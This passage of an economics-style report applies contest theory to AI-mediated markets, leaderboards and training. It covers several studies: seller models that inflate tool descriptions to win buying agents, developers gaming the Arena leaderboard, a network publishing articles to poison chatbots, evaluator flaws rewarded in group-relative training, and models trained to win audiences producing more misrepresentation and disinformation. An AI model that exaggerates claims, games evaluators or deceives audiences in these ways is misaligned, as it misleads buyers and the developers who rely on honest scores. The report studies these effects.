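| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

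The best tool lost at least ten points in seven of the ten combinations of platform and seller model, but in most of those cases buyers were little or no worse off. With the first four models, buyers' success rate never ended more than seven points below where it started, and it ended higher in 11 of 16 markets.

DeepSeek's results on Amazon show how this is possible. The best tool lost 42 points of market share. If all those choices had gone to the second-best tool, and the questions had been typical, buyers' success rate would have fallen by only about four points, because the two tools were nearly equally good. The new descriptions also listed more of the facts that each tool actually returned, which helped buyers match tools to questions. In that respect, some of the rewriting was an improvement, even though the same sellers were making false claims.

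The shift still matters to the company that built the best tool. If it can lose two-thirds of its customers because of wording, it has less reason to pay for further work on quality, and buyers may end up with worse tools later. The experiment could not detect this because the tools did not change.

When Gemini 3.8 Flash played the sellers, they copied one another, and buyers did worse too. In one round, six Amazon tools opened with the same sentence. By the end, buyers chose whichever tool came first in the list for 61–79% of the questions. The researchers shuffled the list every time, so this was close to choosing at random. The best Amazon tool's share was 11%, close to the 10% that signaling theory predicts when ten sellers can freely imitate one another. Tools that could answer few or no questions won 867 to 1,926 of the 7,200 choices in each of these markets, compared with at most 18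 in any market with the other seller models. On Instagram, the buyers' success rate fell from 77% to 40%.

Tang and colleagues conclude that only the sellers' restraint protected buyers in the other markets, since inflated claims could win customers there too. Shorter reruns on Amazon show that this restraint can depend heavily on the sellers' instructions. With Gemini sellers, toolflation became mild when an added sentence asked them to claim only what their tools returned, and became worse when the added sentence instead told them that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller, it stayed mild under both instructions. Vendors write these instructions, and a vendor that expects its rivals to exaggerate has a reason to omit the request for honesty.

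The experiment gave descriptions more influence than they have in most marketplaces. Buyers could not see vendor names, prices, reviews or how many people used a tool, any of which might have steered them away from the worst tools. All ten sellers in a market also ran on the same model, which probably helped their descriptions converge. A market with mixed models might behave differently.

The choice of buying agent also made a large difference. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the Amazon descriptions, Claude Code ended up choosing the best tool 90% of the time, and Codex 8%. How many customers used each agent would have mattered more to the tool's vendor than any likely improvement to the tool.

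### When the platform also competes

Tang and colleagues shuffled the list of tools, but a real marketplace decides the order and can charge for good positions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform and six sellers that learn by trial and error how to profit from the same buying agent. The agent is a softmax formula, not a language model. It adds points for a product's quality, high position, platform endorsement and manipulative description, and subtracts points for its price. The platform chooses how much weight its ranking gives to sellers' bids, and sellers choose how much to bid and how strongly to manipulate.

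Affonso measures harm by consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. Compared with a market in which the platform ranks by quality and nobody manipulates, consumer surplus falls by 27% if only the platform learns and rises by almost 10% if only the sellers learn. If they all learn together, it falls by 37%, although the two separate effects add up to a fall of only 17%.

The combination is so harmful because the platform sells the positions in which manipulation works best. The lowest-quality seller wins 5.5% of sales when the platform ranks by quality and 18.6% when bids affect the ranking. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, since companies at different levels of the market exploit the same weakness. They don't communicate or even observe one another's strategies, so competition laws that depend on finding an agreement would be difficult to apply.

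Sellers' manipulation helps consumers in Affonso's simulation because it assumes that better products have higher profit margins, so their makers can afford more manipulation. Flimsy headphones with a high markup would fit this assumption badly. Berman and Katona's search model produced a similar result when the better site had more to gain from a visitor, and the opposite result when the worse site did.

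Affonso concludes that sellers cannot exploit the agent without the platform's cooperation. Tang and colleagues' results contradict this as a general claim, because their buyers did badly with Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers even though the list was in random order. The results differ because Affonso's agent always observes a product's true quality, and manipulation only adds points on top of that. In the tool market, the agents could judge quality only from the descriptions, which sellers could make uninformative.

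The paper also describes the platform's influence as a switch. When Affonso fixed the weight on bids at various levels up to 67%, the sellers' learning raised consumer surplus by 7–9%. At 100%, it lowered consumer surplus by 69%. But the paper reports no results between 67% and 100%, so the harm might begin anywhere in that range and might build up gradually.

Most of the harm depends on the agent's preference for high positions. Consumer surplus falls by 29% with this bias alone but rises by 10% with susceptibility to manipulation alone. Affonso based the strength of the position bias partly on Allouah and colleagues' experiments, in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top row about 77% of the time when all else was equal. Their estimates imply a rate of only about 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the simulation may overstate the harm from agents like it.

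By the same estimates, the value of a paid position depends on which model the shopper's agent uses. Suppose a product in the bottom row has a 10% chance of being picked, and its seller pays to move it to the top row, where it must carry a "Sponsored" label. Its chance rises to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the label cancels most of the benefit. If most shoppers used an agent like Gemini 2.5 Flash, few sellers would be willing to pay much for a labeled position.

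## Leaderboards, reward models and training data

Developers of the AI models behind buying agents have to win customers too, so they compete for places on public leaderboards. Outsiders compete to influence what the models learn. Training also involves competition, because an evaluator scores a model's answers against one another. The table shows whose resources are used in each case and how well contest theory applies.

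| Contestants | Who pays | Prize | Fit with contest theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers on a shared leaderboard | Each developer | Customers, funding and attention | Good |
| Outsiders who supply training data or preference labels | Each outsider | A model that favors their product or opinion | Partial, because everyone gets the same model |
| Answers before one reward model or judge | The developer training the model | More influence on the model's next version | Poor, because an answer bears no cost |

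### Competing for a win rate

On the leaderboard Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. This model is the softmax rule with two contestants. On Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means a model wins about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%. Arena's judges are people, but some other leaderboards use an AI judge, and developers have similar incentives on both kinds.

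Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, use this rule to model how developers invest. Each developer divides its money among abilities such as coding and math, and its payoff is

uᵢ = (average over rivals j of Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)) − c(xᵢ)

Here θᵢₖ is developer i's ability in category k, wₖ is that category's weight, σ turns a difference in ability into a chance of winning, and c(xᵢ) is the cost of the developer's total investment. A developer's payoff is its average win rate minus this cost.

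Suppose there is one category, and winning every comparison would be worth $1 billion to a developer. A unit of investment costs $50 million, and x units produce an ability of ln(1 + x). If the developers are identical, each buys four units for $200 million. Each then wins half its comparisons, which is worth $500 million, leaving $300 million after the investment. If none had invested, each would still have won half its comparisons and kept $500 million.

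This result doesn't depend on the number of developers. A developer's payoff is averaged across its individual rivals, so it invests as if it had only one. In a Tullock contest for a single prize, by contrast, each new entrant raises total spending. Raman and colleagues also assume that the $200 million builds real abilities that users can benefit from, unlike money spent on a misleading product listing.

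If ability instead rises in direct proportion to investment, a sharp evaluator can rule out a pure equilibrium. A developer that has fallen behind then does better by either investing nothing or jumping ahead of its rival. With two developers, this happens when a unit of investment costs less than a quarter of the evaluator's sharpness, the same threshold as in Hirshleifer's contest between two sellers.

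### When developers converge or specialize

If developers are equally good at turning money into each ability, the model has an equilibrium in which they all build the same kind of AI. They may specialize if their strengths differ. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers compete in two equally important categories, and each is four times as productive in one of them. Each invests only in its stronger category, winning two-thirds of comparisons there and losing two-thirds in the other. Users can choose between two different AIs, but each developer still wins half the time overall, as it would have without investing.

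Developers that invest in different inputs can still end up with similar models. In another example, the leaderboard gives one category 65% of the weight. The two developers invest in completely different inputs, but each chooses the one that mainly improves that category, so their models have almost identical profiles. A leaderboard's weights therefore influence what developers build. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) calculate which weights would serve society best in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*.

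Raman and colleagues analyzed Arena scores in eight categories from March 2024 to September 2026 to see which pattern occurs in practice. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, they found that developers' profiles were about as similar as expected by chance. Some differences lasted, though. For example, Cohere consistently did better than expected in creative writing, and Anthropic worse than expected in English.

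Developers also tended to catch up where they were weak. When a developer replaced its top model, each additional 10 points it had trailed by in a category was associated with an extra 4.8 points of improvement there. An unluckily low score for the old model would exaggerate both the gap and the improvement, but the result changed little when the researchers corrected for this.

The leading models have moved closer together. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. Customers spread out as well. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, the effective number of developers in use rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. (This measure counts a developer with a tiny share of usage as much less than one with a large share.)

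In most of the contest models, closer rivals spend more. But the spread of customers suggests that first place does not bring in the whole market, which would lower spending. The data don't include spending, so they can't show which effect is larger. Raman and colleagues also caution that their results do not prove that leaderboards caused these trends, and that OpenRouter handles only part of AI use.

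### Training for the test

A developer may care more about its rank than about its win rate, especially if being first brings publicity. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, study a model in which developers earn a reward based on their rank and can train their AI for a particular benchmark. They have in mind methods such as collecting practice questions in the test's format, not copying its answers. Training on such questions can raise the score without making the AI much better at anything else.

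Chen and colleagues prove that if developers' choices settle at a pure equilibrium, nobody trains for the test and the ranking is correct. The lowest-ranked developer has no reason to train for the test if doing so won't lift it past the next one. Once it stops, the developer above it no longer needs to train to keep its place, and the same argument applies all the way up. But if some developer can overtake the one above it for less than the higher rank is worth, it will do so, and no pure equilibrium exists.

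They conclude that such leaderboards encourage a continual race. Suppose first place is worth $10 million and second place nothing, the developer of the weaker model must spend $1 million to catch up, and each further point costs both developers the same. The all-pay auction with a headstart then predicts that the developers will spend $9 million between them on average, and that the weaker model will come first 49.5% of the time.

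A developer can overtake a rival on a leaderboard with very little extra training. Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model on practice data for Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. According to their fitted curves, 18 training steps with eight examples each could change the ranking. They suggest that the leaderboard's operator give every model the same training before the test, a method known as tune-before-test. Further practice then adds little, and the better model keeps its lead. If every model first received 3,000 steps, the curves imply that a developer would need at least 384,668 more to overtake a rival.

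The researchers got that last number by extrapolating to more than a hundred times the training they carried out, so it is evidence only that overtaking would become much harder. The remedy also costs the operator money and would require the operator to be able to train every model, including those that developers keep private.

Weaker contestants may rely on routine optimization more than stronger ones do. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, distinguish creative effort, which pays off more for experts, from mechanistic effort, which follows rules and works equally well for anyone. In their model, competition leads weaker contestants, but not stronger ones, to put in more mechanistic effort than they would alone.

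The data come from nearly 1,500 programs that people submitted to machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Stronger contestants used about as many mechanistic techniques as weaker ones, but about 50% more creative ones. They also scored about 4% higher, so the rankings still reflected skill. The model predicts that rankings will stop reflecting skill once AI makes routine work so productive that everyone relies on it. The competitions took place before ChatGPT was released, so their results can't test that prediction. Mechanistic work also isn't always manipulation, since adjusting a program's settings can make it more useful.

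### Testing many versions in private

A developer can also improve its rank by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Arena made this possible by letting developers withdraw versions without publishing their scores. Singh and colleagues examined two million Arena votes and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in 2025.

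Suppose the scores of different versions vary around a mean with a standard deviation of s points. On average, the best of two versions will score about 0.6s above the mean, the best of ten 1.5s and the best of fifty 2.2s. The benefit therefore depends on s, which the two sides disagreed about. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that they had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

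Arena's estimate is reasonable if the versions' scores differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high. But real versions also differ in how much voters like them, and new votes would not remove the part of the gain that comes from those differences.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on Arena. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error, which is true, but a developer that can publish the higher score still benefits from the error.

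Private testing helps developers find their best version, which Arena sees as an advantage. Whether it is an advantage depends on how well votes reflect usefulness. Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a special version optimized for human preference. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena added the publicly available version to the leaderboard for comparison.

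Private tests also give developers data for training. Singh and colleagues reported that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models had together received about 30%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge. The result is therefore weak evidence about human votes, but it shows how much a developer can gain by training for an AI judge. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

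In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also began marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the released model. The second change should remove most of the benefit of luck in private testing.

But Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test multiple versions and see the results privately, and a later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does too. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Without such a limit, a developer that can afford to build and test 27 versions keeps an advantage over one that can afford two. If every large developer tests 27, much of that advantage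 cancels out, but they all still pay for the tests.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes a rule that would make extra copies less useful. Each developer ranks its own models, and no model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it. If a developer enters ten copies of the same model, its best score is always that of the copy it ranked first, so the other nine give it no extra chances at a high score. But an unlucky score for a developer's best model also lowers the scores of its other models, which may give the developer a reason to rank them dishonestly.

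The choice of opponents can affect a model's rank. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding ten copies of a carefully chosen opponent usually raised a model by one to seven places, and once by 15. A model can do unusually well against a particular rival, so its developer can gain by arranging more of those matches. If the Bradley–Terry model described votes perfectly, the choice of opponents would have no systematic effect.

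### Influencing labels and training data

Developers also train models on the judgments of labelers, people who compare answers and say which they prefer. A labeler who wants the model to reflect certain opinions may misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no labeler can get a model they like better by lying, whatever the others report.

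Suppose five labelers rate how cautious a model should be from 0 to 10. Their true preferences are 2, 5, 5, 5 and 8, and the developer uses the average, 5. The labeler who prefers 8 can raise the average to 5.4 by reporting 10. If the labeler who prefers 2 then reports 0, the two exaggerations cancel out, as rewrites by competing sellers do, and the average returns to 5.

If the developer used the median instead, it would stay at 5 throughout, so exaggeration would achieve nothing. But the median can be a poor compromise. If three labelers prefer 5 and two prefer 10, the median is 5, and it would be 5 however far above 5 the two preferences were. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* judges a model by the average welfare of the labelers. By that measure, if each labeler's loss grows with the square of the distance from their preference, the average of 7 would serve this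 group better than the median of 5.

Contest theory explains the conflict between labelers but little about how much effort they put in, because a false report takes no more effort than an honest one. The main harm is that the developer learns less about what people want. The labelers all get the same model rather than dividing up a prize, so those with similar opinions gain from one another's exaggerations.

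Outsiders can also publish text hoping that models will learn from it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that a pro-Russian network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year, apparently aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. In NewsGuard's tests, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Some of the chatbots linked to the network's articles, so at least part of the effect probably came from web search rather than training.

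Publishing text to influence a model's training is a noisier contest than rewriting a product page. A seller can test a new listing on a shopping assistant the same day. Someone who publishes text for training may wait months for the next model, and cannot know whether its developer will collect the text or filter it out. In a Tullock contest, competitors spend less when the outcome is noisier. But AI makes text so cheap to produce that publishing it may be worthwhile even for a small chance of influence.

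### Answers scored against their siblings

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Group-relative training, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares several answers to the same question. If answer i receives a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s

where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so one answer can gain only if another loses.

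Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers, and a flaw in the evaluator adds two points to any answer that opens with a confident sentence. The table shows how the answers' advantages change as more of them open this way.

| Answers with the confident opening | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
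| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

When every answer has the confident opening, it no longer gives any of them an advantage. But an answer without it would score far below the rest, so training preserves it. Publishers who rewrite their pages to avoid falling behind are in a similar position.

The size of the flaw doesn't matter in this example. If the evaluator added only a tenth of a point, the standard deviation would shrink in proportion and the advantages would be the same. Real answers also differ in quality, which increases the standard deviation and weakens the effect of a small flaw. Small flaws are therefore most harmful when a model's answers have become about equally good.

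The analogy with a contest fails on costs. Each seller pays for its own effort and stops adding more when it would cost too much. Here the developer pays for all eight answers, which cost about the same with or without tricks. Since there is no spending by contestants to compare with a prize, the dissipation rate has no meaning. The waste is the developer's computing power and a worse model. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits manipulation somewhat as a cost would.

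A developer also controls the whole training process and can correct the evaluator or end the training on its own, whereas ten headphone sellers would need an agreement to stop their contest. The developer has every reason to intervene once it notices the problem, unless the trick also wins customers.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied training in which a model can win customers with a trick. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

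The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is against the same model before training. False content means product misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
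| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest, for Qwen on social media, was 189%, but from a low starting point. Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its win rate rose, so competition for an audience doesn't always reward falsehood. In Qwen's sales pitches, false claims increased with almost no gain in sales.

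The paper's summary oversimplifies the trade-off by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training methods. Imitation raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised its win rate by 5.9 points and its misrepresentation by 14%.

Real people also preferred the pitches of Llama trained with text feedback to those of the original model, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). A company could therefore profit from such training, so the contest is between companies as well as between answers. Much of the companies' gains would probably cancel out, but the additional false claims would remain. When models trained by the two methods competed, text feedback won by an average of no more than 1.6 points in any task.

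## How much welfare is lost

A full account of the loss from these contests has to cover both what contestants spend and what users lose, without counting anything twice:

loss = resources spent + value lost through wrong winners + improvement displaced + defense and checking − information and quality produced

The welfare loss is the shortfall from a benchmark in which the evaluator can identify the best product and contestants spend nothing to impress it. Payments from one party to another cancel out because one gains what the other loses.

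Bribery in education shows how transfers can cancel out and still leave a loss. Hillman and Long describe societies in which students pay for admission, grades and finished theses. The bribes only move money to officials and instructors, but students pay instead of learning, and employers hire the wrong people because a degree no longer shows who is able. Hillman and Long also note that the holder of a privilege spends money defending it, and those who would have to pay for it spend money resisting it.

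### The account for ten headphone sellers

Suppose the assistant's recommendation leads to 50,000 sales at a profit of $20 each, so the prize is $1 million. All ten pairs have the same price and production cost. The table uses the Tullock lottery's prediction for the sellers' spending, and its other figures are invented.

| Item | Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Resources spent | Each seller uses $90,000 worth of labor and computing | $900,000 |
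| Wrong winners | The assistant picks a pair worth $10 less to each buyer 40% of the time | $200,000 |
| Improvement displaced | The winner leaves out a better hinge that costs $1 and is worth $3 to a buyer | $100,000 |
| Defense and checking | The operator spends $50,000 on filters, and each buyer spends $1 worth of time checking | $100,000 |
| Information and quality produced | Clearer listings save each buyer $3 worth of time | −$150,000 |
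| Net loss | | $1,150,000 |

The hinge counts at $2 a pair, its value minus its cost, because fitting it would also have used up resources.

The net loss is larger than the prize, even though the sellers spend less than that. Hillman and Long note that rational contestants never spend more than the prize on average, but that limit doesn't include harm to buyers or the operator's costs. The mix of losses can also differ greatly. In the software-tool market run by Tang and colleagues, rewriting cost almost nothing and nearly all the loss came from wrong choices.

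If an agency charges a seller $100,000 for work that costs the agency $90,000, only the $90,000 counts as a welfare loss. Similarly, if the recommended seller raises its price by $5 and the same people still buy, $250,000 moves from buyers to the seller, which by itself leaves total welfare unchanged. But the increase raises the value of the prize to $1.25 million, so in the Tullock lottery the ten sellers would spend another $225,000 competing for it.

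The assistant could still be worth using despite a loss of $1.15 million. If it saves each shopper $40 worth of searching, it creates $2 million in value, and the contest uses up a little over half of that.

### Dividing money between manipulation and improvement

How much improvement a contest displaces depends on what each kind of effort does to the score. Let a seller spend m dollars on manipulation and q dollars on improvement, and let its score be

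2a√m + 2b√q

where a and b measure how productive the two kinds of effort are. The next dollar of manipulation adds a/√m points, and the next dollar of improvement adds b/√q. If one of these were larger, the seller could raise its score for free by moving a dollar, so it divides its money until they are equal. This gives

m/q = (a/b)²

If a and b are equal, the seller spends the same amount on manipulation and improvement. If an AI tool then doubles a, the seller spends four times as much on manipulation as on improvement.

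Whether the tool reduces spending on improvement depends on the evaluator's rule. The table shows each seller's spending when ten equal sellers compete for $1 million. Under the ratio rule, a seller's chance of winning is proportional to its score. Under the softmax rule, each extra point multiplies a seller's odds of winning by about 2.7. In the softmax case, the starting values of a and b lead each seller to spend $8,100 on each kind of effort.

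| Rule and tool | Manipulation | Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule, before the tool | $22,500 | $22,500 | $45,000 |
| Ratio rule, after the tool | $36,000 | $9,000 | $45,000 |
| Softmax rule, before the tool | $8,100 | $8,100 | $16,200 |
| Softmax rule, after the tool | $32,400 | $8,100 | $40,500 |

Under the ratio rule, sellers cut improvement by 60% but spend the same amount in total, so total spending doesn't reveal the harm. Under the softmax rule, sellers keep their improvement budgets the same but pay for four times as much manipulation. A seller with a fixed number of engineers might still have to move some of them from the hinge to manipulation.

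Sellers also have reasons besides the score to improve a product. If a better hinge brings repeat customers, a seller will pay for some improvement even when it doesn't raise the score.

### Who turns to routine work

Qiu and colleagues, whose model separates creative from mechanistic effort, also work out which contestants choose each kind as AI improves. They start with the case without rivals, where each contestant's reward depends only on its own performance. The least skilled would do only mechanistic work, the most skilled would do only creative work, and those in between would do both. Better AI raises both skill thresholds, so more contestants do only mechanistic work and fewer do only creative work.

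Competition pushes the least skilled contestants further into mechanistic work, but it can also increase useful effort, because those of middling skill do more of both. Better AI has two opposing effects on how many contestants do only mechanistic work. It makes that work more productive, which raises the number. But it also leads everyone to aim for higher performance, which lowers the number because mechanistic work has diminishing returns. Either effect can be larger.

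With moderately capable AI, the ranking first stops separating weaker contestants, who all perform alike, while stronger ones still stand apart. An assistant that recommends one product might then still find the best, but an employer filling fifty positions could no longer tell many of the candidates apart. Qiu and colleagues add that the ranking takes longer to fail completely if AI also makes the best people more skilled, but that some evidence suggests that AI does the opposite, as students' exam scores fell after they adopted it.

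### The case for productive contests

Economists regard only some contests as wasteful. In *Productive and unproductive competition*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019) classify contests by the ratio of the prize's value to society to its value to the winner. Tullock's contests have a ratio of zero, because the prize only transfers existing wealth. Political lobbying for special favors can have a negative ratio. Guerra and colleagues put advertising between zero and one, but note a long dispute over whether it informs consumers or wastes money. They think a ratio above one may be the most common, because producers rarely capture the full value of their products to buyers.

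Even valuable prizes can attract too much effort. In their model, two firms race to make a discovery, and firm 1 succeeds with probability

h(e₁) / (z + h(e₁) + h(e₂))

where h(e₁) and h(e₂) measure the effect of the firms' efforts and z is the difficulty of the task. Society gains if either firm succeeds, but each firm also gains by beating the other to a discovery that would have happened anyway. Firms therefore compete too hard unless T/V is more than

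1 + h(e)/z

where e is the effort each firm chooses. If both firms fail a third of the time, the discovery has to be worth more than twice as much to society as to the winner before they do too little. If they fail a fifth of the time, it has to be worth more than three times as much.

A shopping assistant nearly always recommends something, so z is close to zero. The threshold then has no upper limit, and effort that only changes which seller wins is always excessive. Effort spent on improvement can be worthwhile because it raises the value of what the winner supplies. In the headphone account, the losses before any benefits are $1.3 million, or $26 per buyer. The benefits would cover these losses if the contest made the headphones and the information about them worth at least $26 more to each buyer, which is plausible for a $300 pair but not for a $30 one. Better hinges on the losing sellers'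 headphones would also count as a benefit if those sellers had customers elsewhere.

### Whether contestants use up the whole prize

Posner counted all of a monopolist's expected profit as a loss. On that basis, he concluded that government regulation probably cost the United States more than private monopoly did, although he called the estimates "highly tentative".

William Rogerson (1979) argued in a reply to Posner that firms with an advantage keep part of the prize, because a firm with lower fixed costs than its rivals still makes a profit when the weakest competitor's profit has fallen to zero. If officials reassign a monopoly periodically, the current holder may also have an edge at the next hearing. Headstarts and cost advantages reduce spending in the same way in the all-pay auction.

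But an advantage may not reduce waste if contestants can win it from one another. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyzes contests in which two rivals fight over many rounds to become or remain the incumbent. If the incumbent's advantage is large enough, their expected profits approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The leader fights hard to avoid becoming the challenger, and the challenger keeps fighting because it will almost certainly get ahead at some point. An assistant that favors whichever product it recommended last month could create a contest like this.

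*Search Contests* (2026) also finds full dissipation, in a model that resembles how a seller might use an AI writing tool. Each contestant pays for random draws, such as drafts of a listing, until it gets one good enough to keep. With N contestants, a prize W and a cost c per draw, each contestant makes W/(Nc) draws on average. Ten sellers competing for $1 million at $100 per tested draft would each go through an average of 1,000 drafts and spend $100,000, using up the entire prize. If AI cut the cost to $1, they would each average 100,000 drafts and spend the same amount. These results don't depend on how much the drafts vary in quality.

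### The Tullock paradox

Observed spending often looks tiny beside the prizes, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox. *Virtuous Capitalism, or, Why So Little Rent-Seeking?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, compares about $3.5 billion of lobbying in the United States with more than $100 billion of federal "corporate welfare". This comparison probably exaggerates the puzzle, since companies also seek favors through campaign donations and by hiring former officials. It also gives an average return, and the next dollar of lobbying may bring in much less. Still, with only two equal contestants, a dissipation rate of 3.5% implies an r of about 0.07 in the Tullock formula, which would mean that effort hardly affected who won.

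Tullock suggested two explanations, and *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) supports both. One is that voters punish politicians who openly give money away, so politicians hand out favors in roundabout, inefficient ways, which makes favors harder to supply. Hillman and Long repeat Tullock's example of bus drivers who drive nearly empty buses on pointless routes because the government couldn't pay them to do nothing. In this case, less of the loss comes from the competition and more from the form of the prize.

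The other explanation is free-riding. An import tariff helps every company in an industry, so each would rather let the others pay for the lobbying. If each unit of lobbying costs the same, only the company that values the tariff most pays anything. But if each additional unit costs more than the last, every company contributes something, and larger groups can spend more in total.

Neither explanation is very reassuring about AI evaluators. A recommendation benefits one seller, so sellers can't free-ride on each other's efforts, and no voters watch the assistant choose. Hillman and Long observe that favor-seeking is easier in autocracies, where a company has to persuade only the ruler or someone close to the ruler, than in democracies, where it may have to persuade a whole committee. A common evaluator is like the ruler in that sellers have only one decision-maker to persuade, but its operator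 can monitor attempts to influence it far more closely than voters can monitor politicians.

Spending may also look small because outsiders rarely see it, as with search optimization and GEO. Even an accurate industry total could be larger or smaller than the true loss. It would include work that helps visitors, such as repairing broken pages or correcting product details, and the optimizers' profits, which are transfers. It would leave out the operators' defenses and the harm from wrong choices, and could easily omit the wages of sellers' own staff. A total from a company that sells optimization would deserve the same caution as Airbyte's account of its success. Comparing the total with the prize would also require knowing sellers' extra profits from being chosen, not just their sales.

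### Overspending in the laboratory

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the prize and sees every payment. In the first laboratory test of the Tullock lottery, published in 1989, pairs of people competed for $8. Theory predicts that each will spend $2, but they spent significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such studies and found significant overspending in 28. In the median study, spending was 72% above the prediction, and in several studies people lost money on average.

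Overspending grows with the number of contestants. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, spending exceeded the theoretical prediction by 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. The prediction itself rises with group size, so total spending works out to about 65%, 121% and 293% of the prize.

Simple error seems to cause part of the overspending. If confused people pick amounts at random, they will spend more when they have more to spend. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four, in which each person should have spent 22.5 units. People who could spend up to 60 units spent 29.3 on average, while people who could spend only 40 spent 21.0. Wrong guesses about rivals are a less likely cause. In this contest, if a rival spends more or less than predicted, the best response is to spend less than predicted, and people overspend even when they can see what their rivals have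 done.

People also like winning. At the end of another of Sheremeta's experiments, more than 40% of participants paid to compete for a prize of zero. Those who spent more on it had also tended to spend more on the real prizes.

*Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Modak Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) re-examines data from 30 Tullock experiments. Earlier analyses of these data confirmed that overspending rises with the number of contestants, but found that it first rises and then falls as budgets grow relative to the prize. A big marketing budget therefore won't necessarily make a seller more wasteful.

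Companies have more at stake than laboratory participants and more time to learn, so they may make fewer errors, but they can still misjudge what their spending achieves. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows that when contestants overestimate the effect of their own effort, more of them enter, and their total spending can exceed the value of the prize. Overconfidence raises each contestant's effort when it is mild relative to the number of contestants and lowers it when it is strong. Sellers who believe an optimizer's exaggerated promises would fit this model well.

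### Contests between AI agents

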